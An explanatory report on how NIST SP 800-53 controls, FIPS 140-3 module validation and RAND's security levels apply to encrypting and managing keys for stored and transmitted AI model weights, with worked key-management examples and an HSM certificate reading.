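# FIPS 140-3 validated cryptography and key management for encrypting AI model weights

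## Model weights, encryption and the federal standards

Model weights are the numbers an AI model learns during training. A computer stores them in files and loads them into memory each time it starts the model. Anyone who copies the files and has suitable hardware can run the model, so developers encrypt them. In the United States, two federal documents from the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) shape that encryption. NIST Special Publication 800-53 (SP 800-53) is a catalog of security controls, some of which call for cryptography. FIPS 140-3, a Federal Information Processing Standard, sets requirements for the hardware or software that performs the cryptography, and laboratories test products against it. NIST wrote both documents for computer systems in general, and they are easier to apply to stored weights than to weights in use. Encrypting a file on a disk is routine,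 but the chip that runs the model needs the weights decrypted, and new chips reach the market years before anyone has validated their cryptography.

### What weights are and where copies lie

A large language model is mostly a long chain of matrix multiplications, and the weights are the entries in the matrices. *Securing AI Model Weights* (RAND, 2024) treats the weights as the part of an AI system most worth guarding, because they are the product of the computing power, training data and algorithmic refinements used to make it. It cites estimates of $78 million to train OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. Running a finished model cost less than half a cent per thousand tokens (a token is a word or a piece of one). Someone who steals the weights can therefore run the model without paying to train it. The thief also needs the model's architecture, but that is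 a much smaller secret that many more employees know, and an attacker might infer it from the structure of the weights.

The size of a weight file follows from simple arithmetic:

size = number of parameters × bytes per parameter

A parameter is one learned number. One trillion parameters at two bytes each take up 2 terabytes (TB). Storing each number in one byte halves that but loses some precision. A model of 70 billion parameters at two bytes each takes up 140 gigabytes and fits on a cheap portable drive. A training run also saves checkpoints so that it can resume after a crash. These are usually several times larger than the weights alone because they also hold the training algorithm's running statistics for each parameter.

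RAND counts the large size of model weights as an advantage for the defender, since large transfers are easier to notice or block. The advantage is modest on a fast network, where a 10-gigabit-per-second line can carry 2 TB out in about 27 minutes. The size also makes encryption more work, because every load and every transfer runs terabytes through a cipher.

A valuable model also exists in many copies. RAND lists five environments that need protection:

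- the training cluster
- the research environment, where staff fine-tune and study trained models
- internal deployment, for the developer's own use
- the servers behind a public interface
- on-premises deployment, where a separate organization runs the model itself

Backups and the clouds of partner companies hold further copies of the weights. Lisa Thiergart, who co-leads an industry group on AI security called the SL5 Task Force, said in a talk (Thiergart (2025), in *Security*) that weights were sometimes still kept on researchers' laptops, a practice she expected to fade. Extra copies matter because a thief needs only the least protected one. RAND includes "additional (less secure) copies" among its 38 ways of stealing weights. It knows of at least one case, arguably two, in which one of the most capable models of its time leaked irreversibly.

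If a model's developer has published its weights for anyone to download, there is no point in keeping a copy of them secret.

### Data at rest, in transit and in use

Security engineers distinguish three states of data. Data at rest is on a storage medium such as a disk, tape or removable drive. Data in transit is crossing a network. Data in use is in a computer's working memory while a processor reads and changes it. SP 800-53 covers all three states because it applies to any system that "processes, stores, or transmits" information.

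The terms describe where the data is, not whether anything is moving, so weights on an encrypted drive in a courier's van are at rest. A model is commonly in all three states at once, with an encrypted file on a storage server, a second copy on its way to another site, and a third loaded into accelerators (the chips, such as GPUs, that do a model's arithmetic) and processing queries.

Ordinary encryption protects weights well in storage and in transit, but not while the model is running. An accelerator computes on unencrypted numbers, so the weights have to be readable in its memory. Protecting them there depends on hardware that prevents anyone else from accessing that memory.

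### The encryption involved

Symmetric encryption uses one secret key both to scramble data and to recover it. The usual algorithm is AES, the Advanced Encryption Standard, with a key of up to 256 bits. A 256-bit key is 32 bytes long and has about 10^77 possible values, too many for anyone to try. AES is fast, and processors have circuits for it, so it is the natural choice for encrypting terabytes of weights.

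Encryption alone does not prevent tampering. In some common modes of AES, an attacker without the key can flip a bit in the decrypted file by flipping the same bit in the encrypted one, so a model's weights could be altered without anyone noticing. Authenticated encryption detects such changes by computing a short tag from the encrypted data and the key. On decryption, the software recomputes the tag and rejects the data if the two tags differ. AES-GCM, the most widely used scheme of this kind, adds a 16-byte tag to each piece of data it encrypts.

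Public-key encryption uses a pair of keys. Anyone may have the public key and encrypt with it, but only the holder of the matching private key can decrypt. Two machines that have never shared a secret can therefore communicate safely, provided each can verify whose public key it has. The method is too slow for bulk data, so in practice it is used to deliver or agree on a symmetric key, which then encrypts the data. The same kind of key pair can be used for digital signatures, which the holder of the private key creates and anyone with the public key can check.

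Encrypting one key with another ties these pieces together. Suppose a developer has a 2 TB weight file:

1. The developer generates a random data key and encrypts the file with it.
2. The developer encrypts the data key under a second key, the wrapping key, and stores the result next to the file.
3. The wrapping key stays in a hardware security module (HSM), a tamper-resistant device that uses keys internally and does not release them in readable form.
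4. A server that needs the model sends the wrapped data key to the HSM. If the server has permission, the HSM unwraps the data key and returns it, and the server decrypts the file.

Access to the file now depends on access to the wrapping key, a small object kept in one guarded place. Replacing the wrapping key requires re-encrypting only the 32-byte data key, not the 2 TB file. However, a server that has received the data key can keep it, and replacing the wrapping key doesn't protect the file if the data key has already leaked.

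### What the two standards do

NIST's *Security and Privacy Controls for Information Systems and Organizations* (2020) is the fifth revision of SP 800-53. It groups its controls into 20 families, from access control to supply chain risk. A control is a numbered safeguard, and an enhancement is an optional addition that strengthens it. An organization starts from a baseline, a preselected subset of the controls that NIST publishes separately in SP 800-53B, and adjusts it to the system's risks. A set adjusted for one kind of system is called an overlay. NIST (2025) issued Release 5.2.0 of the catalog on August 27, 2025, mainly to make software updates and patches more secure, and did not change the baselines.

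FIPS 140-3 is much narrower. It applies to the cryptographic module, meaning the hardware, software or firmware inside a defined boundary that performs the cryptography. NIST's *Security Requirements for Cryptographic Modules* (2019) covers areas such as a module's interfaces, self-tests, physical security and key handling, at four levels of increasing strictness. Accredited independent laboratories test vendors' modules. The Cryptographic Module Validation Program (CMVP), which NIST runs with the Canadian Centre for Cyber Security, reviews the results and issues the certificates.

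According to the notice in the Federal Register (2019), the first version of the standard appeared in 1994 and the second, FIPS 140-2, in 2001. The third, FIPS 140-3, took effect on September 22, 2019, and testing against it began a year later. The document is short because the technical requirements are in an international standard, ISO/IEC 19790, which NIST adopted with modifications. Seven of the 17 organizations and individuals who commented on the plan to use the ISO/IEC standard worried that small organizations and academics would have to pay to read it.

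SP 800-53 covers where a system needs cryptography, and FIPS 140-3 covers whether a given cryptographic module is acceptable. NIST tells agencies that if cryptography is required, it must be validated, and that data under unvalidated encryption counts as unprotected plaintext. If an agency decides that a backup of model weights needs encryption, and the backup software uses AES in a module without a certificate, then for compliance purposes the backup is unencrypted. The algorithm is the same as in a validated module, but nobody independent has checked that this module implements it properly.

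A "validated" module has been tested by a laboratory and has a certificate number, while "compliant" means only that the vendor believes its product meets the requirements. NIST cautions in the standard that conforming to it is not enough to ensure that a particular module is secure.

### Who has to follow them

The U.S. Code's *Federal agency responsibilities*, a section of the Federal Information Security Modernization Act (FISMA), makes the head of each federal agency responsible for securing the agency's information and information systems, including systems that a contractor or other organization runs on the agency's behalf. SP 800-53 is mandatory for those systems. Agencies must also follow FIPS 140-3 when they use cryptography to protect sensitive but unclassified information, including in modules that contractors operate for them.

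National security systems fall outside FISMA's ordinary rules and follow their own instruction, CNSSI 1253, which draws on the same catalog of controls. Agencies may use modules approved for classified work in place of validated ones.

Neither document binds an AI developer that keeps its weights on its own servers and sells to the public, but that changes when the developer or a cloud company runs a model for an agency. The weights usually belong to the vendor and are not the agency's information, so the controls cover them chiefly as part of the system that handles the agency's data. Cloud services usually go through FedRAMP, the federal authorization program, whose requirements come from SP 800-53.

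Others follow the standards by contract or by choice. NIST encourages state governments and private companies to use the catalog, and private organizations can also use FIPS 140-3. The Texas A&M System, for example, maintains its own catalog and brought it into line with Release 5.2.0 a week after NIST published it (*Updated Security Control Standards Catalog, September 2025*, 2025). An AI company also has reason to adopt the standards voluntarily, because its auditors and customers already know them and, with a certificate, buyers don't have to take the vendor's word for the cryptography.

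### RAND's five security levels

Neither federal standard includes a method for deciding how much protection a particular model needs. Most discussion of that question uses the terms of the 2024 RAND report, which drew on interviews with 32 experts from government, AI companies and the security industry. The report defines five security levels, SL1 to SL5, by the attacker that a system can probably withstand, and each level includes the measures of those below it. These levels are unrelated to the four levels of FIPS 140-3, which grade a single module. The table lists the measures most relevant to encryption and key management.

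| Level | Attacker | Measures in RAND's benchmark |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs and untargeted mass attacks | Encryption of stored weights, on a best-effort basis |
| SL2 | Professionals making moderate or opportunistic efforts | All keys in a key management system; encryption in transit |
| SL3 | Crime syndicates and insiders | Central storage on dedicated devices; interfaces that make copying hard |
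| SL4 | Standard operations of leading state cyber agencies | Confidential computing, where available; hardware limits on output rate |
| SL5 | Top-priority operations of the most capable states | Storage on a completely isolated network; no alternative way to recover keys |

SL2 already includes encryption of files and network traffic. Most of the later measures concern people with legitimate access and machines that hold decrypted weights. SL4 adds confidential computing, which runs a workload in a hardware-isolated area that the machine's own operator should be unable to read. The experts overwhelmingly agreed that it was the strategic next step for protecting weights, although RAND judged it not ready for production in mid-2024.

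They disagreed about the higher levels as a whole. Some thought the SL3 measures would hold off any attacker, and others thought that no system could seriously hinder a top-priority state operation. RAND described SL5 as not yet achievable and said its benchmarks were neither a complete standard nor a compliance regime. The benchmarks do draw on several federal documents. For example, SL3 includes NIST SP 800-171, a set of requirements for contractors that hold sensitive government information, and SL4 includes the FedRAMP High standards. In May 2025 Thiergart guessed that most leading developers were finishing SL2 and moving toward SL3, but the companies do not publish their levels.

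*Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), whose authors include Sella Nevo and Henry Bradley from the original RAND report, extends that report's framework to a harder target, the techniques and know-how behind a model, which can leak through a conversation or a glimpse of a screen. It renames the original levels weight security levels (WSL1 to WSL5) and builds a parallel set for insights on top of them. A company might reasonably hold its weights at WSL4 and its insights at only the second insight level if it thinks thieves are more likely to target the weights. Encryption protects insights less because they are partly in people's heads, and the main defense the report proposes is compartmentalization, so that few people or systems hold a complete insight.

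A separate group, Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues (2026), wrote *SL5 Standard for AI Security* as an overlay on SP 800-53, partly so that organizations already using NIST's controls could see what SL5 would add. It sets FIPS 140-3 Level 3 as the minimum for devices that encrypt traffic between sites. The contributors it thanks include security executives from Anthropic and OpenAI, but this does not amount to an endorsement by either company. The document is a preliminary draft (version 0.1) and is not binding.

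## What SP 800-53 requires for encrypted weights

SP 800-53 has no control specific to model weights, so they fall under the same controls as any other file. Most of those controls contain blanks that the organization fills in, either by writing its own value (an "assignment") or by choosing from a short list (a "selection"). NIST follows each requirement with a discussion that explains the control and gives examples but adds no requirements. FIPS validation appears mostly in these discussions, so most mentions of it are not requirements.

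SP 800-53B sets low, moderate and high baselines for systems where a breach would do limited, serious, and severe to catastrophic harm, respectively. An agency rates its system and starts from the matching baseline. Some enhancements are in no baseline, so an organization adopts them only if it chooses to or another rule requires them.

The table covers the controls that apply most directly to encrypted weights. NIST changed none of them in Release 5.2.0. "NSA-approved" refers to cryptography that the National Security Agency accepts for classified information.

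| Control | Requirement | Baselines | For a weight file |
|---|---|---|---|
| SC-12 Key establishment and management | Manage keys under the organization's own rules for generation, distribution, storage, access and destruction | All | Covers both the data key and the wrapping key |
| SC-12(1) Availability | Keep information available if users lose their keys | High | Losing a data key must not mean losing the model |
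| SC-12(2) Symmetric keys | Use FIPS-validated or NSA-approved key management | None | Covers AES data keys |
| SC-12(3) Asymmetric keys | Choose one of five approved sources or methods | None | Covers key pairs that identify servers or deliver data keys |
| SC-12(6) Physical control of keys | Keep physical control of keys when an outside provider encrypts stored information | None | Matters for weights in a commercial cloud |
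| SC-13 Cryptographic protection | Determine the uses of cryptography and implement the types required for each | All | The developer names the encryption it will use |
| SC-28 Information at rest | Protect the confidentiality, integrity or both of listed information | Moderate, high | Applies if the weights are on the list |
| SC-28(1) Cryptographic protection | Use cryptography to prevent disclosure and modification of listed information | Moderate, high | Requires encryption of listed weight files |
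| SC-28(3) Cryptographic keys | Store keys under chosen safeguards or in a hardware-protected store | None | Covers where the wrapping key is kept |
| SC-8 Transmission | Protect the confidentiality, integrity or both of transmitted information | Moderate, high | Covers copies between sites and loads from storage |
| SC-8(1) Cryptographic protection | Use cryptography to prevent disclosure, detect changes or both | Moderate, high | Usually TLS (the protocol behind https) or IPsec (encryption of network packets) |
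| CP-9(8) Backups | Use cryptography to prevent disclosure and modification of listed backups | Moderate, high | Covers backup copies at every site |
| MP-4 Media storage | Physically control and securely store listed media | Moderate, high | Covers tapes and drives that hold weights |
| MP-5 Media transport | Protect, track and document listed media outside controlled areas | Moderate, high | Covers drives in a courier's hands |
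| MP-6 Media sanitization | Remove information before disposal, release or reuse | All | Covers retired storage drives |
| MP-7 Media use | Restrict or prohibit listed types of media, and ban portable devices without an identifiable owner | All | Covers USB ports on machines that can read weights |
| IA-7 Module authentication | Authenticate to cryptographic modules as the applicable standards require | All | Covers anyone who asks an HSM to unwrap a data key |

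### Rules for keys

SC-12 applies whenever a system uses cryptography, and STIGViewer's *Cryptographic Key Establishment and Management* lists it in all three baselines. An organization that encrypts weights therefore has to write rules for each stage of a key's life. NIST does not set the content of those rules but refers readers to its separate guides on key management, so a company could keep its keys in an HSM or in a file on the storage server.

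The high baseline adds SC-12(1), which covers lost keys. If the only copy of a data key is lost, the weight file it encrypted can't be recovered, even from backups encrypted under the same key. NIST describes escrow, in which someone holds a spare copy of the key, as common practice. Escrow conflicts with RAND's benchmark for SL5, which allows no alternative way to recover keys, since a spare key is one more thing to steal. SC-12(1) requires the information to remain available, not the key, so a second copy of the weights encrypted under an unrelated key would also satisfy it. That copy would need equally good protection.

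SC-12(2) is the only entry in the table whose requirement text mentions FIPS validation, and no baseline includes it. SC-12(3) is looser and offers five options. Four involve NSA or Defense Department methods or key material distributed in advance, and the fifth is certificates issued under the organization's own requirements.

SC-12(6) is also optional. No baseline includes it, so a high-impact system can leave its keys with a cloud provider and still meet the baseline. The control would matter to a developer that rents storage, because a provider that encrypts the weights and holds the keys can also decrypt them. Read literally, it requires the developer to have physical possession of the keys, so a service that lets customers manage keys in the provider's own data center would not satisfy it.

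### Stored weights and backups

SC-28 covers information at rest on internal and external drives, storage networks and databases, regardless of the type of device or how often the information is accessed. A checkpoint that a cluster reads every hour is therefore still at rest between reads. Once a server loads the weights to run the model, the loaded copy is being processed and SC-28 no longer covers it.

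The more important limit is that SC-28 covers only the information the organization chooses to list. A company that runs a model for an agency might list the agency's records, user passwords and system settings. It could easily leave out the weights because they belong to the company, and nothing in SC-28 would reveal the omission.

SC-28 on its own doesn't require encryption. NIST mentions other methods, such as scanning file shares and using write-once storage. Only SC-28(1) requires cryptography, and it requires protection against both disclosure and modification. Encryption by itself therefore meets SC-28(1) only if it also detects tampering, as authenticated encryption such as AES-GCM does.

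SC-28(1) also lets the organization choose whether to encrypt a whole drive, a single file or part of a file, and any of these can satisfy the control. These options protect against different attackers. Whole-drive encryption makes the data on a stolen drive unreadable, but an intruder on the running server can read the files because the drive is already unlocked.

CP-9(8) applies nearly the same wording to backups, at both the main site and any alternate site. A training checkpoint could fall under either control because it is a working file but also a kind of backup, kept mainly for recovery after a crash. Listing checkpoints under both controls avoids having to choose between them.

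Backups also need testing, and NIST suggests decrypting a random sample of files from the backup site and comparing them with the originals. Testing weights this way takes the data key out of storage and creates a decrypted copy, so the organization needs rules for where the test runs and what happens to the copy afterward.

### Networks and removable media

SC-8 applies to internal networks as well as external ones, including the data center network that the weights cross each time a server loads the model from central storage. Encryption can meet the base control, and so can physically protected cabling.

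SC-8(1) requires cryptography but, unlike SC-28(1), lets an organization choose whether to use it to "prevent unauthorized disclosure", "detect changes", or both. An organization that selected only change detection could comply by sending 2 TB of readable weights with a cryptographic check value that lets the recipient detect alterations. Anyone who intercepted the transmission would have a copy of the model.

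Encryption leaves the size and timing of a transfer visible. SC-8(4), an optional enhancement, covers ways to disguise them. Without it, someone watching an encrypted link could see that terabytes had moved between two sites and infer that a new model had arrived.

The media controls mostly cover physical handling. NIST gives a locked drawer as an example of secure storage under MP-4 and a locked container as one way to protect media in transport under MP-5. Earlier versions of the catalog had separate enhancements for encrypting media, but NIST has withdrawn them and moved their content into SC-28(1). The requirement to encrypt a drive of weights sent by courier therefore comes from SC-28(1), and it applies only if the organization has listed removable media there. MP-5 also requires the organization to record the trip and restrict transport to authorized people, who may include outside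 couriers.

Encryption helps with disposal under MP-6. One accepted technique is cryptographic erase, which destroys the key and leaves the encrypted data in place. Destroying a 32-byte key is much quicker than overwriting 2 TB, but cryptographic erase works only if every copy of the key is destroyed and the drive never held the weights unencrypted.

MP-7 is directly relevant to insiders because a 70-billion-parameter model fits on a portable drive. The organization decides which media to restrict or prohibit on which machines. NIST suggests disabling ports, covering them with physical cages, or allowing only approved devices. A stricter option, MP-7(2), prohibits media that resist sanitization, which NIST says include solid-state drives and USB storage. An organization that ships weights on drives would find this hard to adopt, because those are the obvious devices to use.

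### How FIPS validation becomes mandatory

SC-13 requires an organization to determine what it uses cryptography for and to implement the types of cryptography it has specified for each use. The control leaves both the uses and the types for the organization to define. Its discussion section describes FIPS-validated and NSA-approved cryptography as "generally applicable" standards and suggests when an organization might specify each. NIST withdrew an earlier enhancement called "FIPS-Validated Cryptography", SC-13(1), and folded it into the main control.

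SC-13 is easy to misread as requiring validated cryptography. In the blog post *The Brown M&M's of NIST 800-53*, Vaughan (2024) describes searching the catalog for the word "validated" and finding only a few hits. SC-13 stood out because it applies to every baseline. But the word appears in the control's discussion, not its requirements, so a company that adopts the catalog voluntarily could fill in the blank with an unvalidated product.

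The discussion of SC-13 ends with a reminder that cryptography must follow applicable laws and standards. For federal agencies, these include FIPS 140-3, regardless of what they specify under the control.

IA-7 similarly requires authentication to a cryptographic module to meet whatever standards apply, though it has no blanks to fill in. Its only reference is FIPS 140-3. NIST explains that a module may need to identify the operator and check that the operator's role permits the requested service. For weights, the most important service is unwrapping a data key, and the "operator" is usually a program running on a server.

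FedRAMP sets the SC-13 value for cloud services. Cloudaware's *SC-13 Cryptographic Protection (L)(M)(H)*, which reproduces the FedRAMP High text, gives it as "FIPS-validated or NSA-approved cryptography". The accompanying guidance applies the control to all use of cryptography, including hashing, random number generation and key generation. A provider that encrypts weights with a validated AES module therefore also needs validated cryptography to generate the data key and to compute the hash that identifies the file. myctrl.tools' *SC-13 Cryptographic Protection* shows the same value for the Defense Department's cloud impact levels 4 to 6. Level 6 covers classified information up to Secret.

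FedRAMP High fills in several of the other blanks too:

- **SC-12:** key management follows federal requirements.
- **SC-8 and SC-28:** the provider protects both confidentiality and integrity.
- **SC-8(1):** cryptography both prevents disclosure and detects changes.
- **CP-9(8):** the requirement covers all backup files.
- **MP-5:** digital media with sensitive information must have FIPS-validated or NSA-approved encryption before leaving a controlled area.

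These values rule out sending unencrypted weights with only a check value. However, FedRAMP lets the provider specify which information SC-28 protects, so a provider could meet the High baseline without listing its weights. The SC-12 value also adds little because it only refers to the federal rules.

### Two ways to protect one checkpoint

Suppose a developer that is not subject to federal rules voluntarily adopts the moderate baseline. It has a 2 TB checkpoint on a storage cluster and must fill in the blanks for SC-12, SC-13 and SC-28. The table shows a minimal and a strict set of answers.

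| Blank | Minimal | Strict |
|---|---|---|
| SC-12: generation | An administrator creates one key on the storage server | A validated module creates a new data key for each checkpoint |
| SC-12: distribution | Administrators copy the key to servers that need it | Data keys travel only in encrypted form |
| SC-12: storage | A file on the storage server | The wrapped data key sits next to the checkpoint, and the wrapping key stays in an HSM |
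| SC-12: access | All storage administrators | Named training servers, with two people approving any other use |
| SC-12: destruction | When someone deletes the checkpoint | Within a day of the checkpoint's retirement, with a signed record |
| SC-13: uses | Encrypting stored checkpoints | Encrypting stored, transmitted and backed-up weights; generating and wrapping keys; hashing and signing files |
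| SC-13: types | AES-256-GCM from an open-source library without a certificate | Approved algorithms in FIPS 140-3 validated modules, with Level 3 for the HSM |
| SC-28: property | Confidentiality | Confidentiality and integrity |
| SC-28: information | The checkpoint file | The checkpoint, every full or partial copy, and the keys |
| SC-28(1): location | The storage cluster | Every server, drive and removable device that holds a copy |

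Both plans can pass an assessment because each is complete. An assessor checks that the organization has defined its values and that the system matches them. The minimal plan even satisfies SC-28(1), since AES-256-GCM protects against both disclosure and undetected changes.

Both plans use the same cipher and key length, but they protect the key differently. Under the minimal plan, an intruder with administrator rights on the storage server would find the encrypted checkpoint and its key on the same machine. Under the strict plan, the intruder would find the encrypted checkpoint and a wrapped key, and would still have to get the HSM to unwrap it. Neither plan would stop an intruder who controlled a training server, where the weights are already decrypted.

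The plans also differ in how many copies they cover. Training servers often keep a temporary copy of a checkpoint on a local drive to speed up loading. The minimal plan covers only the storage cluster, so an unencrypted copy on a training server would not violate it.

NIST says that the strength of encryption should match the sensitivity of the information. In the federal process, a senior official must also accept a system's remaining risk before it can operate. That official could reject the minimal plan because it stores the key beside the file, but this is a matter of judgment, and another official might accept it.

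If the same checkpoint were on an agency's system, the developer would have to stop using the library without a certificate. The developer could replace it with a validated software library and leave the key in the same file on the same server. Validation would give the agency better reason to trust the encryption, but the intruder in the example would still get the weights.

SP 800-53 allows this much freedom because the same catalog covers payroll databases, satellites and hospital equipment, and one set of key rules would not suit them all. NIST's method for narrowing the choices is the overlay.

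### An overlay written for weights

The SL5 Standard is the most developed attempt at such an overlay for frontier AI. Its listed authors are Lisa Thiergart, Yoav Tzfati, Peter Wagstaff, Luis Cosio, Philip Reiner and someone named only as Guy. Version 0.1 is dated March 2026 and appeared as a preprint in May. The SL5 Task Force, a nonprofit founded in March 2025, produced the standard after about nine months of workshops and research with a technical group of around 100 people from AI labs, government and data center companies.

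The task force assumes an attacker with the equivalent of 1,000 experts, several years and a budget of up to $1 billion. It wants AI labs to be able to reach SL5 by 2028 or 2029, and to switch to it within six months of deciding to. Thiergart and colleagues therefore began with measures that take years to prepare, such as secure buildings and new chip features. They call the result a partial overlay and plan to base the complete version on the Defense Department's impact level 6.

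Each entry quotes the control and adds guidance, but only some entries fill in any blanks, and the organization chooses the remaining values. Version 0.1 has no entries for SC-12, SC-28(1) or any of the contingency planning and media controls, so it would leave most of the blanks in the checkpoint example open. Its entry for AC-3(2), which requires two people to approve sensitive actions, is the closest it comes to a rule on who may use keys. The guidance for that entry emphasizes operations on the most capable models and on the keys that protect them, and suggests splitting knowledge of a secret between people as one way to enforce the requirement.

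The overlay's entry for SC-13 sets a Level 3 minimum for encryptors between sites and otherwise leaves the uses and types of cryptography to existing frameworks and the organization's own policies. One of those frameworks is CNSSI 1253, the instruction for national security systems, which Thiergart and colleagues describe as specifying FIPS-validated cryptography for all components that support it. An AI accelerator with no validated module would not support such cryptography, so the requirement would not cover it.

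The draft also leaves open whether Level 3 is enough or whether NSA-certified "Type 1" encryptors would be better. It suggests that Type 1 encryptors, which meet a higher standard but are available only to the government and its contractors, may be preferable if the government cooperates.

NIST's control SC-28(3) lets an organization protect cryptographic keys either with safeguards of its choosing or in a hardware-protected key store. The overlay by Thiergart and colleagues requires the hardware option for accelerators in "weight enclaves", the isolated networks where systems have direct access to the weights. Each accelerator must have its own secure component for keys, which the host computer cannot read. Some of those keys are built in during manufacturing and let the chip prove its identity.

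This arrangement differs from the example in NIST's discussion, a Trusted Platform Module, which is typically a small security chip on a computer's main board. Keys held there serve the host computer. In the overlay, the host is a potential threat to the keys because an attacker may have taken it over. The guidance covers keys on the accelerator but does not specify an HSM for the wrapping keys used for the central weight store. An organization would have to add that requirement itself or take it from another framework.

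### NIST's own overlays for AI

NIST is also developing overlays for AI systems. It published a concept paper on August 14, 2025, calling the project Control Overlays for Securing AI Systems (COSAiS). On October 20, 2026, it renamed the project Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems (COSIS), following an executive order that directed agencies to write "Super Intelligence" in place of "Artificial Intelligence". The new name does not limit the project to more advanced systems.

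NIST's *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems COSIS*, the project's web page, lists five planned use cases:

- adapting and using generative AI, such as an assistant built on a large language model
- using and fine-tuning predictive AI
- using a single AI agent
- using several AI agents together
- security controls for AI developers

The page lists "model weights and configuration settings" and training and test data as examples of the specific components that the overlays will address. Rules on encrypting weights seem to belong in the use case for developers, since developers hold the original files and most of the copies.

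NIST has been slow to develop its AI overlays. In January 2026 it released an annotated outline for the predictive AI use case and asked for comments by February 13 to consider for a first public draft. When NIST updated the project page in October, it still listed only that outline and the concept paper as overlay documents. For now, an organization that wants to apply SC-12, SC-13 and SC-28 to weights has no NIST overlay to take parameter values from.

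## What FIPS 140-3 validation tests and what it leaves out

A FIPS 140-3 certificate applies to a single cryptographic module, in the exact versions that a laboratory tested. It is good evidence that the module runs its algorithms correctly and handles keys as the standard requires, but much weaker evidence about the rest of the product, and it doesn't cover who may use the keys. Anyone who relies on a certificate when encrypting model weights therefore needs to know which parts of the product are inside the module.

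### What the laboratory tests

The vendor defines the module's boundary, and the laboratory then tests what is inside it. The boundary may enclose a single file for a software library, or a circuit board and its casing for an HSM.

The requirements fall into 11 areas:

| Area | What it covers |
|---|---|
| Module specification | The boundary, versions, algorithms and approved mode |
| Interfaces | The ports through which data, commands and keys enter and leave |
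| Roles, services and authentication | What each kind of operator can do, and how operators identify themselves |
| Software and firmware security | Checks that nobody has altered the module's code |
| Operating environment | The operating system and hardware under a software module |
| Physical security | Resistance to opening, drilling and tampering |
| Non-invasive security | Resistance to attacks that only measure the module, such as its power use |
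| Sensitive security parameters | How the module creates, stores, moves and erases keys |
| Self-tests | Checks at startup and during operation |
| Life-cycle assurance | Development, delivery and installation |
| Mitigation of other attacks | Extra defenses that the vendor claims |

The *FIPS 140-3 Cryptographic Module Validation Program Management Manual* (NIST and the Canadian Centre for Cyber Security, 2025) sets out the testing method. The test standard breaks the requirements into statements that must be true of the module. For each statement, the vendor supplies evidence and the laboratory carries out a prescribed check. The vendor pays the laboratory, but the CMVP helps decide which laboratories keep their accreditation.

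A separate program, the Cryptographic Algorithm Validation Program (CAVP), checks algorithms by running the vendor's code on test inputs and comparing the results with known answers. An AES implementation that returned the wrong output for some key lengths would probably fail, but one that returned the right output and took slightly longer for some keys would pass, even if an attacker could use the timing to work out the key.

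Random number generation needs a separate test because a key is no harder to guess than the seed used to generate it. If a module starts its random number generator from a seed with only 40 bits of unpredictability, it can still produce 256-bit keys that look random, but an attacker can run the same generator on all 2^40 possible seeds (about a trillion) and try each resulting key. CAVP testing would not reveal the problem because the generator gives the correct output for every seed.

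The CMVP therefore evaluates the source of the randomness (the entropy source) and has issued separate certificates for these sources since April 2022. The vendor submits samples of the source's raw output and a report on how it works, and two CMVP reviewers check the documents. NIST strongly recommends that vendors evaluate physical noise sources under several operating conditions, and after December 31, 2026, they must do so, according to NIST's *FIPS 140-3 IG and RFG Announcements* (2026).

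Non-invasive security is the only area with no requirements for a module to meet. When NIST published FIPS 140-3 in 2019, it described the non-invasive requirements as the main change from the previous version. Six years later, the CMVP's manual marked the area "not applicable" by default because NIST had not set any test criteria. Vendors can have defenses against non-invasive attacks assessed under "mitigation of other attacks", but a module can get a certificate without any.

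### The four levels

The first version of FIPS 140 introduced four security levels to suit data ranging from low-value office records to information that protects lives, and locations ranging from guarded buildings to completely unprotected ones. Each level includes the requirements of those below it.

| Level | Main additions | Typical module |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Approved algorithms and self-tests, with little or no physical protection | A software library |
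| 2 | Visible evidence of tampering; operators authenticate to a role | A network device with tamper-evident seals |
| 3 | Stronger resistance to tampering; operators authenticate as individuals; tighter rules for moving keys in and out | An HSM |
| 4 | Detection of physical attack from any direction; multi-factor authentication | A few specialized HSMs |

The laboratory rates each area separately, and the lowest rating becomes the overall level. For example, the OpenSSL FIPS Provider, part of a widely used open-source encryption library, received Level 3 for life-cycle assurance but Level 1 overall, according to NIST's *Certificate #4985* (2025).

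The same certificate lists physical security as not applicable because a software library has no casing. The library uses the memory of whatever computer it runs on. Level 1 validation does not imply protection against someone with full control of a storage server, who could read a data key from the server's memory while the library is encrypting weights.

It also has a caveat that matters for data keys: "No assurance of the minimum strength of generated SSPs (e.g., keys)." SSPs, or sensitive security parameters, are keys and similar values. A software library usually gets its random seed from the surrounding system, which is outside the tested boundary. The laboratory can confirm that the library turns a good seed into a good key, but it can't confirm that every server will supply a good seed. An organization could avoid relying on the server by generating data keys in an HSM with a validated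 entropy source.

### Reading an HSM's certificate

Entrust's nShield 5s is a Level 3 HSM on a card that plugs into a server. Each certificate comes with a security policy, the vendor's public description of the module and how to operate it. The entries below combine Entrust's *nShield 5s Hardware Security Module FIPS 140-3 Non-Proprietary Security Policy* (2026) with certificate data from *nShield 5s Hardware Security Module* (2026), a page by sec-certs, a project that collects security certificates.

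| Field | Entry for certificate #5329 |
|---|---|
| Status | Active, first validated June 15, 2026 |
| Sunset date | August 18, 2029 |
| Overall level | 3 |
| Hardware | PCA10005-01, revision 03 or 04 |
| Firmware | Primary 13.4.5, recovery 13.2.4, bootloader 1.1.0 or 1.4.1 |
| Caveat | Valid when installed, initialized and configured as the security policy specifies |
| Not applicable | Operating environment, non-invasive security, mitigation of other attacks |

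The certificate covers only the listed hardware and firmware, so it doesn't cover a card with newer firmware, even if that firmware is more secure. Entrust supplies a command that reports the full firmware build, which should be 13.4.5-751-56c6f1db. By September 11, 2026, sec-certs had recorded four further validation dates for this certificate, so a copy of the entry saved in June may be out of date. An older listing, NIST's *Certificate #4765*, covers the same hardware and firmware but carries the extra caveat "Interim validation".

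The module's boundary is the heat sink and the outer edge of the hard resin around the circuit board. Entrust also sells the card inside two network appliances, the nShield 5c and the nShield HSMi, which let many servers share one HSM. The certificate covers the card in those products but not the appliance around it.

The caveat makes the certificate conditional on configuration. The administrator has to create a "Security World", Entrust's name for the set of keys and cards that work together, in fips-140-level-3 mode. In that mode the HSM offers only approved services and will not import or export secret keys in readable form. Users are expected to check the mode themselves with a command that lists the active settings. If a buyer skips these steps, the HSM may not be running as a validated module, even though the model is validated.

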